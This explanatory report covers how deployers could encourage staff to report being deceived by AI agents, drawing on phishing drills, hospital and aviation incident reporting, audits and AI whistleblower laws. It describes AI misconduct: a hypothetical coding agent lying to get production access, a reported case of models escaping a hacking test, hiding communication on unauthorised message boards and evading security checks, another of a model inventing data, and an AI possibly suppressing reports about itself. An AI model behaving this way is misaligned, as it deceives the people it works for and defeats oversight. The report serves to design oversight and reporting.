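A deployer could ask for reports in any message that tells operators an agent has misled them. It shouldn't expect the same results, because the university's pages asked people to report the next suspicious email, not to admit a mistake the university didn't know about.

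### Should staff face simulated AI manipulation?

A company could test its operators with simulated manipulation, much as it tests them with simulated phishing. For example, it could have a coding agent request access to the production servers and give a false reason, then measure the share of people who approve the request and the share who report it. Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment was similar, but its participants were choosing a book, not doing their jobs.

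Surprise tests could damage trust more than phishing tests do, because the employer would be using a tool it supplied to deceive its own staff. Some extra suspicion might be healthy, but operators may waste time checking harmless requests if they stop trusting the tool, and may not report anything if they stop trusting their employer.

People may also start to assume that every strange request is a test. One of Lain and colleagues' interviewees had fallen for two of the three fake emails and still believed they had never received real phishing at work. Another said they had been sure two emails were bad but opened them anyway. An operator who thinks the security team wrote a suspicious request has little reason to report it, so the company should ask people to report such a request even when they are fairly sure it is a drill.

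Failing a test can also be unpleasant. Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated Stress*, studied an unannounced phishing test at a manufacturer with more than 16,000 employees. They invited people to fill in a questionnaire immediately after clicking on the email or reporting it, but only 408 (5.4%) did. Those who clicked were more stressed and less confident about dealing with phishing than those who reported the email. The test may not have caused all of this difference, because nobody measured stress beforehand and stressed people may be more likely to click. Most respondents considered such tests effective.

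Hydari and colleagues raise a different concern, that tests without consequences may embolden people. Staff who spent at least 20 seconds on the training page were slightly more likely to click again than those who left within ten. But everyone who clicked saw a page, so the researchers could not compare them with people who clicked and saw nothing. The Swiss experiment included that comparison, and people who saw the page were less likely to fail all three tests.

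An announced drill would avoid most of the harm to trust. Lain and colleagues suggest replacing surprise tests with emails that are labelled as tests and ask people to practise reporting them. They compare this to fire drills, which changed from surprises into scheduled exercises. If phishing tests work mainly as reminders, a company may get the same benefit without tricking anyone. Operators could read a few requests from an agent, look for the false reason and fill in the real reporting form. They would then know where to find the form and what information it requires before they need it.

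An announced drill can't show how people behave when they are busy and not expecting a trick. A compromise is to tell staff that tests will happen without saying when. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) describes a year of phishing tests run this way at 20 companies with just over 1,300 employees. Anyone who failed had to take a short course before going back to work. The rate of successful attacks halved within six months, but this measures how often people were fooled, not how often they reported the emails. The emails also varied greatly in difficulty, with failure rates from 0% to 36%, and the main comparison was with the employees' own results before the training.

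People can keep reporting even when they are tested regularly. In the earlier 15-month study, which also varied the feedback reporters received, Lain and colleagues found no significant decline in reporting over time. This finding is less certain to hold for AI, because operators may deal with dozens of requests a day and have less patience for fake ones.

A company that wants to try simulated attacks should begin with announced drills and use surprise tests only after staff representatives have agreed to the rules. It should keep individual results from managers and ensure that approving a fake request has no real effect. The tests should include the kinds of false reasons that have fooled its operators before. Hydari and colleagues found that a click on one email raised the chance of another click by 11.1 percentage points when the next email used the same persuasion tactics, but by only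 4.1 points when it used none of them.

The most useful drill would measure whether people report their own mistakes. Phishing tests usually can't do this, because the training page immediately tells people they failed. In a drill with an AI agent, the company could delay telling them. A day after the engineer approves the fake request, a routine notice could mention that the tests run without production access, much as the colleague's remark did in the original example. The company would then give the engineer a week to report the approval before explaining that it was a drill. It could also promise a waiver to a random half of the participants beforehand and see whether more of them report than in the other half.

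## How should reports be made, handled and counted?

Even when operators know where to find the reporting form, it has to be quick to use, and someone has to read their reports. The best evidence on both points comes from the 15-month phishing study by Lain and colleagues, in which the company gave about 21,000 employees a reporting button and recorded every report.

### A button in the email program

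The button sat in Outlook's menu bar, and the company advertised it in its internal news before the tests began. Most employees with the button also received eight fake phishing emails each, at random times. The paper's introduction gives the number of these participants as 14,773, but the results use 14,733, which fits the total of 117,864 emails. Participants reported 9.4% of the fake emails. Office workers who often used computers reported 22%, compared with 7.6% for people such as shop staff, who mostly used one specialised program.

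People did not seem to tire of reporting, and reports increased when two new fake emails went out in August 2020. Still, 71% of participants never reported anything, and 90% of those who did reported six emails or fewer, so the company was relying on many people who each helped occasionally.

About 10% of the reports of fake emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, 20% within 15 minutes and 30–40% within half an hour. The company had not sent thousands of copies at once, as an attacker might, so Lain and colleagues used these figures to estimate what would happen in a real attack. They expected an email that reached 100 people to produce between 8 and 25 reports, probably including one in the first five minutes.

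The 68% accuracy figure for the reports seems to include the fake emails, which employees were always correct to report. Of the 7,191 real emails they reported, 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters. Only the other 1,289, or 18%, were real threats. A deployer should therefore not expect two-thirds of its reports about AI to be correct.

False alarms took up little staff time because an automatic filter did most of the triage. The company set this filter to run slower and stricter checks than the one that screens incoming mail. IT staff decided only 689 of the 7,191 cases, about 1.5 a day, and overruled the filter in 50 of them. Correct reports also helped find many other phishing emails. For the last five months of the study, a search for emails that resembled the reported ones found 252 large phishing campaigns, totalling 28,830 emails.

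Reports about AI would be harder to sort automatically. A filter can follow a link to check where it leads, but checking whether tests needed production access takes someone who knows the tests. A second AI system might be able to check by running them, but the company would then be trusting one AI's account of another. Without any filter, the Swiss company would have had about 16 real emails a day to check. At 15 minutes each, that is four hours' work a day, which a company with 21,000 employees could manage.

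### Admitting the click

When employees pressed the button, they could tick a box to say that they had followed the link or opened the attachment. The IT department then knew that it might have an incident to deal with as well as an email to block.

Half of the participants saw no training page after they entered a password or enabled an attachment's macros, so they had to realise for themselves that something was wrong. Only 6% of those who fell for an email in this way reported it immediately. Of those who did, all but 3.7% ticked the box to admit that the email had fooled them.

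This is encouraging but limited evidence for the box. The 6% is at most about 130 people, and Lain and colleagues could not count anyone who saw the box, decided not to report and closed the window. They also did not compare the form with one that had no box.

Many people also seemed to admit things they had not done. In 13% of the reports of fake emails, the employee had ticked the box even though the company had no record of a click. Lain and colleagues call these people overly cautious, but some may have been right. Three of the eight fake emails had attachments, and the company could not detect when someone opened one without enabling its macros. An unnecessary admission leads only to a short check, which does much less harm than missing a real mistake.

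### Did feedback make people report more?

The company also tested whether replies encouraged people to keep reporting. It randomly chose half of the participants to hear the result of every report they made. The others heard back only when they had reported a legitimate email. Lain and colleagues conclude that learning they were right made people report more, but they compared 2,046 people who had received a positive reply with 2,201 other reporters, instead of comparing the two randomly chosen halves. The other reporters included people who were eligible for positive replies but had reported only legitimate emails.

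This comparison is biased in favour of feedback. Someone who reports ten emails is more likely to be right at least once than someone who reports one, so keen reporters were more likely to count as having received positive feedback. The comparison could have shown a difference even if nobody read the replies. But if each half contained about the same number of reporters, the researchers moved only about 80 people into the comparison group, so the bias may not explain the whole result. Comparing the two halves as the company originally assigned them would avoid this bias, and the data already exist.

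### Fifty thousand reports at a bank

*An Analysis of Phishing Reporting Activity in a Bank* (Doing, Barbaro and colleagues, 2024) examined 50,000 emails that staff reported between January 2022 and April 2023. The bank's approximately 60,000 employees could report an email by pressing a button or forwarding it. An outside company then classified the email and sent the employee the result.

| Classification | Share of reports |
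|---|---|
| No threat | 34.8% |
| Malicious | 26.1% |
| The bank's own simulated phishing | 23.4% |
| No direct threat, but best ignored | 13.3% |
| Not enough information to classify | 2.5% |

Excluding simulations, 45% of the reported emails were harmless. Employees had understandable reasons for reporting many of them. In mid-December 2022, the bank's staff received a genuine email asking them to change their expired passwords within 60 minutes, and enough of them reported it to cause a visible peak in the data. Time pressure appeared in 80% of the harmless emails that people reported and in 72% of the malicious ones.

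Doing and colleagues argue that training can never get people to report only malicious emails, because attackers copy the look of real ones. They recommend telling employees who report a harmless email that they were right to send it in. The same advice applies to reports about AI, since an honest agent often needs the same permissions as a dishonest one. If the engineer in the earlier example reported a request that turned out to be legitimate, a reply that said only "false alarm" might discourage them from reporting again.

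Reporting out of caution can still disrupt work. When a bank employee pressed the button, the email went straight to their deleted items, and they had to retrieve it if it proved genuine. Doing and colleagues therefore want companies to confirm quickly whether a reported email is genuine. A deployer has to decide what happens to the agent while someone checks the report. If pressing the button switched the agent off, an engineer with a deadline might put off reporting until the evening. Freezing the disputed permission would usually be enough, and the agent could carry on with its other work.

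About 500 people, less than 1% of the bank's staff, reported an email each week. The number rose during waves of simulated phishing, as people who had not reported before began to do so. Reports of harmless emails also rose during and after the main wave, but reports of malicious ones did not. This was not a controlled experiment, so other events may have contributed, but the pattern suggests that drills can make people more willing to report without making them better at spotting real attacks.

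### One witness instead of a hundred

Even a low report rate is enough to catch most phishing campaigns. Suppose an attacker sends the same email to 100 employees, and each of them independently has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.9^100 ≈ 0.99997

so the company would hear nothing only about once in 38,000 such attacks. A private conversation between an operator and an agent has one witness, so the chance of a report is just 10%. If the company doubled its report rate to 20%, it would gain almost nothing against the mass email but would hear about twice as many of the private conversations.

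The agent may use the same false reason on one operator after another. If each operator reports it with probability *p*, the first report will come, on average, from operator number 1/*p*.

| Chance that each person reports | At least one report from 100 recipients | Report from a single witness | Average number of operators misled by the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 99.8% | 6% | 17 |
| 10% | 99.997% | 10% | 10 |
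| 30% | almost 100% | 30% | 3 |

The 6% in the table is the share of deceived employees who reported at once in the Swiss study. At that rate, an agent could mislead 16 operators before anyone spoke up. A phishing email might reach all 16 in the same minute, but an agent might take months to mislead them one by one, using each permission it gained along the way.

Real recipients are not fully independent, so the chance of hearing about a mass email is lower than the formula gives. A very convincing email may fool all 100 of them, and people who do spot it may assume that a colleague has already reported it. But with 8 to 25 reports expected per 100 recipients, at least one is still likely. When there is only one witness, nobody else can make the report if that person doesn't. The 10% is the chance that someone both notices the manipulation and reports it. In the bookshop experiment, about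 a fifth of people noticed that the chatbot was steering them, so if half of those had reported it, the report rate would have been about 11%.

One remedy is to have a second engineer witness every request for production access. At Verizon's reporting rates of 11% for people who clicked and 20% for users overall, the chance that at least one of the two reports a false reason is 1 − 0.89 × 0.80, or about 29%. The second engineer must only observe, because if they also have to approve the request, both people have a mistake to admit and the chance falls to about 21%. Having two people watch every request would be too expensive, so most of the improvement has to come from making it easier for the person who erred to report.

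### A form for reporting an AI conversation

Many existing feedback tools would not help the engineer much. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, worked with the online marketplace eBay to examine how 32 AI products collect feedback. Users often could not easily find the tools, did not understand the wording or had little to gain from using them. The researchers also note that OpenAI partly blamed a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for making a 2025 version of ChatGPT too sycophantic. A report of suspected manipulation should therefore go to a person who can investigate it, not just into the ratings that developers use to train the model.

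A better form might work like this. The day after approving the request, the engineer learns that the tests never needed production access. They open the old session and press "Report this" beside the approval, and the company's server attaches the transcript. The engineer picks "It gave a reason that proved false" from a short list of observable events and adds one line about the tests. They tick a box marked "I acted on this" and send the form. Within the hour, a named member of the security team replies that the agent no longer has the permission.

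Of these features, the single click has the most direct support, because employees kept using the Swiss company's button for 15 months. For AI, the button also has to work in old sessions, since people often discover later that the AI gave them a false reason. Someone who used a private account has no company button, so a web form and a phone number should lead to the same team.

Automatically attaching the transcript saves effort and prevents the common mistake of leaving out evidence. The outside company could not classify 2.5% of the bank's reports (about 1,250 out of 50,000), mainly because employees had reported the email incorrectly, for example without its text. An engineer describing an agent's argument from memory would probably leave out more. The server should take the transcript from its own records, because an agent that can edit files might alter a copy on the engineer's computer,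 and an agent's summary of its own behaviour could be false.

The "I acted on this" box needs to collect less information than the one in the phishing study, where the Swiss company could not see some of its employees' clicks. The engineer's approval is already in the logs, so the form could show it, with its time, and ask only whether the agent's reason influenced the engineer. That might feel less like a confession. The promise not to punish reporters should appear next to the box, so that people read it before they tick. To test whether the box discourages people from reporting, a company could give half of its staff a form without it and ask them the question in a later message.

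Reports also need to go through a channel that the suspected AI cannot access. An assistant with access to the engineer's email could read or delete a report sent by email. If the same model sorts the company's support tickets, it could give the report a low priority or summarise it misleadingly. Nobody seems to have tested how much this matters, and it can't be inferred from phishing research, because a phishing email cannot interfere with the reporting button. But the precaution is easy to take. The form can run on a separate system, and people or fixed rules can do the first sorting.

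Privacy matters because an AI transcript may contain much more than the incident. By default, the form could attach the request, the approval and the few exchanges before them, and show the engineer exactly what it will send. An engineer whom an assistant had persuaded gradually would need to attach more of the conversation. The staff representative proposed earlier could keep the rest of the transcript in case investigators need it. No direct evidence supports this feature either, although the pilots in New Zealand who disabled their cockpit recorders show how people may react when they fear how a record could be used.

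A quick reply to a report should at least avoid blaming the person who made it. *Intimacy as Service* describes what happened when a few users of AI companions (chatbots that act as friends or partners) tried to report harmful experiences.

One participant in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) received a "wall of legalese" from a moderator, who suggested that the participant had probably tried to trick the chatbot into breaking its rules. Another left a service because its developers became confrontational with people who raised legitimate problems. This evidence comes from a handful of consumers, not employees, but an engineer who reported a problem and was asked "What did you type to make it do that?" would probably not report another. The evidence that positive replies increase reporting is weaker than Lain and colleagues suggest, but a short reply takes little time.

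Finally, one named person should be responsible for each report until it is resolved. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), found that 11 of 40 harmful events reported by hospital staff went into separate systems that individual departments ran. The people responsible for patient safety mostly learned of these from later summaries. In one case, a nurse recorded a pressure sore in a wound log, and the safety staff saw it only at the end of the month. An engineer's report could similarly sit with the IT helpdesk or the AI agent's supplier while the agent kept its access.

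| Feature | Evidence so far | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| One click | Direct, from phishing | Whether a longer form would get fewer reports |
| Transcript attached | Indirect, from incomplete bank reports | Whether it makes people reluctant to report |
| "I acted on this" box | Some, from phishing | How many people it puts off |
| Route outside the suspected AI | None | Whether AI systems interfere with reports |
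| Privacy limits | Indirect, from aviation | How much of a transcript people will share |
| Prompt reply | Suggestive but biased | Its effect on people who have a mistake to admit |
| Named owner | Indirect, from hospitals | Whether it speeds up the response |

### When more reports are good news

If the form works, reports will increase, and managers may think that the agent has got worse. A 1996 hospital study by Edmondson shows how misleading that conclusion can be. She expected units with better leadership to make fewer drug errors. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, investigators spent six months counting errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals, using daily chart reviews, visits and confidential reports. The rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days and were higher in units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more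 highly (a correlation of 0.74).

Edmondson's explanation was that people in the better-led units were more willing to report errors. To check this, she separated errors known only through voluntary reports from those that also showed up in the charts. Good coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with the first kind and a statistically insignificant 0.31 with the second. If good managers had caused more errors, the charts should have shown a similar pattern. A second researcher, who had not seen the error rates, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. That ranking closely matched the error rates, with one exception. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

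With only eight units, a correlation of 0.31 doesn't rule out a real link. Edmondson also accepted that her data could not separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected, so the study can't show that the open units were safer. It does give a good reason not to rank teams by how many errors they report. If one team of engineers reports 12 false reasons in a quarter and another reports none, the second may have a more honest agent, or its members may be afraid of their manager.

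Other counts are more informative. Doing and colleagues suggest counting how many different people report, since a rising total could come from the same few enthusiasts. A deployer could also track the share of reports with the "I acted on this" box ticked. If that share stayed near zero while the total rose, the deployer would be hearing mainly from bystanders. It should count reports from drills separately, because they made up almost a quarter of the bank's total. None of these counts measures how many incidents go unreported, so the deployer also needs a second source of information.

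### What hospital records show

Hospitals have such a source in their patients' medical records. For the 2012 study, doctors reviewed the records of a national sample of patients in Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, who had left hospital in October 2008. They found 302 cases in which medical care had harmed a patient. HHS OIG then asked each hospital whether its reporting systems had captured the event. Hospitals answered for 293 of them, and staff had reported 40, or 14%. Staff had reported two of the 18 most serious events, which led to death or permanent disability.

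Administrators attributed most of the gap to staff not seeing the event as something to report, which accounted for 62% of all the events. Often there had been no obvious error, or the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were of a kind that staff normally reported but had not reported this time. Administrators blamed lack of time or the belief that a colleague would do it. They did not mention fear of punishment, but they may not have known what their staff feared.

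Whether staff reported an event depended heavily on whether they recognised it as reportable. They reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of 17 catheter-related events, such as infections. The 34 hospitals whose administrators gave interviews all told staff to report any harm, but none kept a list of the events it expected them to report. HHS OIG recommended creating one. This supports giving operators a list of observable AI events, although a list can also lead people to ignore events that aren't on it. In 9% of the cases, staff had not reported the harm because it was not on their hospital's mandatory list.

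HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. According to the companion memo, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), reviewers found 299 harmful events among 770 patients, and hospitals replied about 266 of them. Of those 266, the hospitals had captured 94 and missed 49%, and it was unclear whether they had captured the rest. In the earlier study, hospitals had missed 86%.

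Hospitals seem to have improved, but their staff may not have become much more willing to report, because the later figure also counts events found through other kinds of surveillance. Of the 94 captured events, reviews of medical records flagged 54% and systems that monitor patients in real time flagged 40%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, so they were still confused about what to report.

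Hospitals did not always act on the events they captured. In the follow-up figures Fierce Healthcare gives, hospitals had investigated 17 of 48 events, and 11 of those investigations led to improvements. A deployer should therefore record how many reports it received and what it did about each one.

### An audit for AI approvals

A deployer can copy the hospital method by reviewing a random sample of the requests its operators approved. Suppose operators approve 20,000 requests in a quarter, and the company draws 1,000 of them. Reviewers check whether the agent's stated reason for each request was true, without knowing which requests people reported. For the engineer's approval, they would try to run the tests without production access. If they find 20 false reasons, or 2%, the company can estimate that there were about 400 in the whole quarter. If operators correctly reported 40 false reasons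 that quarter, that is about 10% of the estimated total.

The company could instead check how many of the 20 false reasons in the sample had been reported, as the inspector general did, but so few cases give only a rough answer. If operators had reported two of the 20, the true report rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Dividing all 40 correct reports by the estimated total narrows the range to roughly 7% to 16%. This division works only if the company judges reports by the same standard as the audit and counts each incident once.

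The audit also makes it possible to interpret a change in the number of reports. Suppose correct reports double to 80 in the next quarter:

| Audit result in the next quarter | Estimated false reasons | Share reported | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of approvals had a false reason | 400 | 20% | Operators report more readily |
| 4% of approvals had a false reason | 800 | 10% | The agent gives more false reasons |

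Checking 1,000 approvals by hand, at ten minutes each, would take one person about four weeks. An automated tool like the one Sharma and colleagues used on conversations with Claude could do the first pass. That tool grouped and summarised similar conversations, but it could rarely show what users did next. A deployer is better placed to find out, since it can check the agent's claims against its own systems and ask the operator. The deployer should still have people check some of the approvals that the tool marks as honest, or it will never learn what the tool misses.

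If one approval in 1,000 involved serious deception, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 37% chance of containing none. The company could therefore target its sample by reviewing a larger share of the approvals that would do the most damage if the reason given for them were false, such as production access or permission to stop asking for approval. It could then weight the results so that the extra cases don't distort the overall estimate.

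Some manipulation would escape the audit. Reviewers may believe the same convincing lie that fooled the operator, and they cannot see conversations in private accounts. The estimated report rate therefore covers only deception that a careful reviewer could detect. People probably report a smaller share of the deception that reviewers miss, so the true report rate is likely lower than the estimate.

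The company also has to decide how to treat the operators behind the unreported cases. Punishing them would raise the expected loss from silence. In the earlier model, with a penalty of 100, silence had an expected loss of 1 and reporting under a full waiver had a loss of 2. Auditing one approval in 20 would add about five percentage points to the chance of discovery, which would raise the expected loss from silence to about 6. The engineer would then do better to report.

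But operators who think the audit is meant to catch them may move their work to private accounts, which neither the audit nor the button covers. A compromise is to calculate the report rate first, then invite the operators the audit implicates to report under the same waiver as everyone else, as US airlines do with employees implicated by a colleague's report. Operators who may have believed the agent until then would get a fair chance to explain, and the company would learn what the agent had told them.

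## What channels and legal protections exist for reporting AI behaviour?

An operator misled by an AI system can report the incident to their employer, the system's developer or a public authority. By late 2026 all three had channels of some kind, but most were meant for people exposing somebody else's wrongdoing or a flaw in a product. They offered little protection to someone who had to admit their own mistake.

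### What the AI companies offer

Users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can rate a reply or send feedback from within the product. OpenAI also looks for unreported problems. Where users' settings allow it, AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for points where the user's mood worsened, then assess whether misaligned behaviour by the model caused it. This may catch replies that upset people, but it would probably miss the case of the engineer who gave the coding agent access to the production servers, because the engineer was satisfied with the agent's reason until the next day.

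OpenAI has published the most detailed rules for its own staff. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets employees, interns and contractors report concerns anonymously through an "Integrity Line". The policy's examples of AI safety concerns include a model producing misleading outputs that could cause harm, so suspected manipulation would qualify. The company forbids retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith, meaning with a reasonable belief that something is wrong.

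If the engineer worked at OpenAI, this policy would protect them for reporting the agent, but it does not promise leniency for approving the agent's request. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include improper system access, so the engineer might be reporting their own misconduct as well as an AI safety concern. The definition of retaliation also excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so a manager could probably give the engineer a poor review for the approval, as long as the report was not the real reason.

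The review process doesn't suit the engineer's case well either. OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions and escalate them if they need more attention. Its compliance team then checks whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. That could help an employee who thinks a launch is premature, but the engineer needs somebody to withdraw a permission the same day.

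In September 2026 OpenAI announced a procedure better suited to incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that any employee may flag suspected misalignment for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases take longer. Employees who want an incident made public can appeal to senior leadership if the reviewers disagree.

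The company released six cases with the announcement. In one, a model searched public code for exposed access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts, and invented earnings data when it could not find the real figures. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the cases as behaviour observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October, nearly a year before the announcement. OpenAI may therefore have found some of them long after they happened. Fried and Sabin do not mention who found the cases, so it is unclear whether an employee reported any of them.

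The other companies have published less. According to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), Anthropic had a public policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing the risks of more capable models. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by January 2026.

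OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not appear to publish how many reports of strange model behaviour their staff make, or to promise leniency to employees who report their own errors. AIWI found no commitment in OpenAI's policy to tell the board, staff or public how much people use its reporting channels. AIWI also warns that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be legally enforceable, because US technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss staff at will.

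AIWI advises people with high-stakes concerns to consult a lawyer before they report internally. It cites research finding that over 90% of retaliation cases against companies under US whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally, though this may partly reflect how many people tell their employer first. The advice is sensible for someone accusing their managers, but if the engineer spent a week finding a lawyer, the agent would keep its access for another week. A clear waiver would make that delay unnecessary.

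Even when staff notice a problem, the information may not reach the people who need it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board. Their team rebuilt the affected system and testing resumed, but by 8 July the agents had set up another message board.

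OpenAI does not attribute this failure to fear or embarrassment, so a waiver might not have helped. The company has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test. Reports from staff are useful even where a company has automatic monitoring. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that the agents evaded automated security checks but put less effort into avoiding humans.

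### Bounties and flaw reports

Some developers pay outsiders to find flaws. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to drop its safeguards across many different requests. Google opened a bounty programme for AI security flaws the same year, but asks people to report problems with the content a model produces through the product's feedback tools. These programmes suit researchers who set out to make a system misbehave and can show how they did it. They suit the engineer less well, because he or she was doing ordinary work and may never get the agent to repeat its false reason.

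*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a broader arrangement for general-purpose AI. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form. Developers would accept reports of many kinds of flaw and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to other organisations the flaw might affect, so a deployer could learn that its coding agent had given the same false reason elsewhere. The legal protection would be less useful to the engineer, who fears their employer rather than the agent's developer.

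The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign its safety chapter have to give users and other third parties clear channels for reporting serious incidents, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). A false reason given by an AI would probably not count as a serious incident if it had not yet caused any damage.

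### What the law protects

Incident laws require companies to tell the authorities about certain events, and whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing people who speak up. None of the AI laws below waives penalties for the reporter's own mistake, although the EU does so in aviation.

| Law | Whom it protects from retaliation | Protection for one's own mistake |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's incident rules | Nobody, because the duty falls on companies | None |
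| EU Whistleblower Directive | People who report breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | None |
| California's SB 53 | Certain staff at developers of the most advanced models | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody, because the duty falls on companies | None |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a US bill) | People who report AI dangers or violations | None |
| EU aviation regulation, for comparison | Aviation staff who report safety events | Yes, with exceptions for serious misconduct |

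Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, the code of practice sets deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but the firm cautions that this has not yet been tested in practice.

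Deployers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will also have to report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. The EU has postponed the start of this duty from August 2026 to December 2027 for most such systems and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A coding agent would not normally count as high-risk. Even where the duty applies, it gives the company a reason to want the facts but does not protect the employee who supplies them.

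Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It also covers former employees, job applicants, contractors and volunteers, according to the EU appendix to OpenAI's policy. People can report to their employer or to an authority, and can go public in limited circumstances. But the directive may not apply when an AI agent lies to an engineer, because that can happen without anyone breaking the Act.

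In the US, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that the three laws define this term in the same, very narrow way. Three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

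Arnold and Llerena doubt that even the Hugging Face breach clearly met this definition. The engineer's case would more clearly fall outside it, because the agent deceived a customer's employee, not its developer. Arnold and Llerena want authorities to collect reports of unexpected behaviour before any harm occurs, because incident reports are meant to help people find out how dangerous the behaviour was.

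SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only staff at the developers who are responsible for handling critical safety risks. According to AIWI, the law's requirements include monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly summaries for officers and directors. The monthly updates would address a common complaint among the aviation workers Norman surveyed, that they heard nothing after reporting.

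However, under SB 53 an employer can defend a penalty by proving that it would have imposed the same penalty for an independent reason, and the employee's failure to check something before approving it might be such a reason. The employee could reply that the company learned of the approval only from the report. That argument might succeed, but few people would want to rely on it when deciding whether to confess.

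New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), employees in New York can use the state's general whistleblower law, which covers serious and specific risks to public health or safety. An AI's lie that led someone to grant one unnecessary permission would rarely meet that standard.

Wilson and colleagues support the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley that Congress had not passed when AIWI reviewed the law in January 2026. They want employees to be able to report significant public risks, illegal acts and broken safety commitments to their employer or the government. The protection would cover contractors, and companies could not use confidentiality agreements to block these reports. If the Department of Labor did not decide a retaliation complaint within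 180 days, the employee could take it to federal court.

The 180-day limit addresses a problem that Wilson and colleagues found in aviation, where an investigation prompted by the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett took nearly four years. But their proposal is still for people who accuse their employer, as Barnett did. AI has no equivalent of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which US pilots can use to report their own errors.

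### Could AI have its own confidential reporting system?

A shared reporting system would be most useful when the same AI product misleads people at many companies. Before TWA Flight 514 crashed, another airline had discussed a near miss only with its own pilots. Similarly, if 30 companies each discover that a coding agent lied about needing production access, each may treat it as an isolated error. Wilson and colleagues describe a related problem at Boeing, where whistleblowers who did not know about each other could not give a complete account of the company's failings.

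The European AI Office would be an awkward choice to run such a system, because it can investigate developers and the Commission can fine them. US pilots distrusted the Federal Aviation Administration's own reporting scheme for the same reason. The UK's AI Security Institute might be a better host, since it understands the technology and has no power to fine anyone. A non-profit could also run the system if companies and staff representatives both trusted it. AIWI's Third Opinion service already lets insiders put questions to independent experts anonymously, but it does not collect incident reports.

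It is less clear what penalty the system could waive. The FAA can promise not to suspend a pilot's licence because it controls the licence. No AI regulator licenses engineers to approve an agent's requests, so none has a comparable penalty to waive. The engineer's employer controls the penalty, so a useful waiver has to bind the employer.

Companies could agree to this waiver when they join the system and put it in their employment contracts, which would partly answer AIWI's concern about enforceability. It could cover honest and prompt reports of an AI system's false statements, and any logs the employer opened because of the report. Legislators could instead copy the EU's aviation regulation, which restricts how employers use reports. A law would apply to companies that would never volunteer, but it would probably take years, whereas a voluntary system could start with a few willing deployers.

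US hospitals can already report AI safety events to patient safety organisations, which collect confidential reports of medical errors. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommended that hospitals report these events voluntarily, with identifying details removed. A 2005 federal law forbids hospitals from punishing employees for reporting to a patient safety organisation in good faith, but doesn't stop hospitals from disciplining employees for the error itself if they have other evidence of it. There seem to be no published figures on how many AI events hospitals have reported this way.

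cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* recommends a different part of the aviation model. cep, a European think tank, points to independent accident investigators, who examine test flights as well as certified operations. Investigators of this kind could have studied the Hugging Face breach even though the main model involved was not on the market. But they begin work after somebody knows that an accident has happened, so they would not replace a system that encourages people to report accidents nobody else has noticed.

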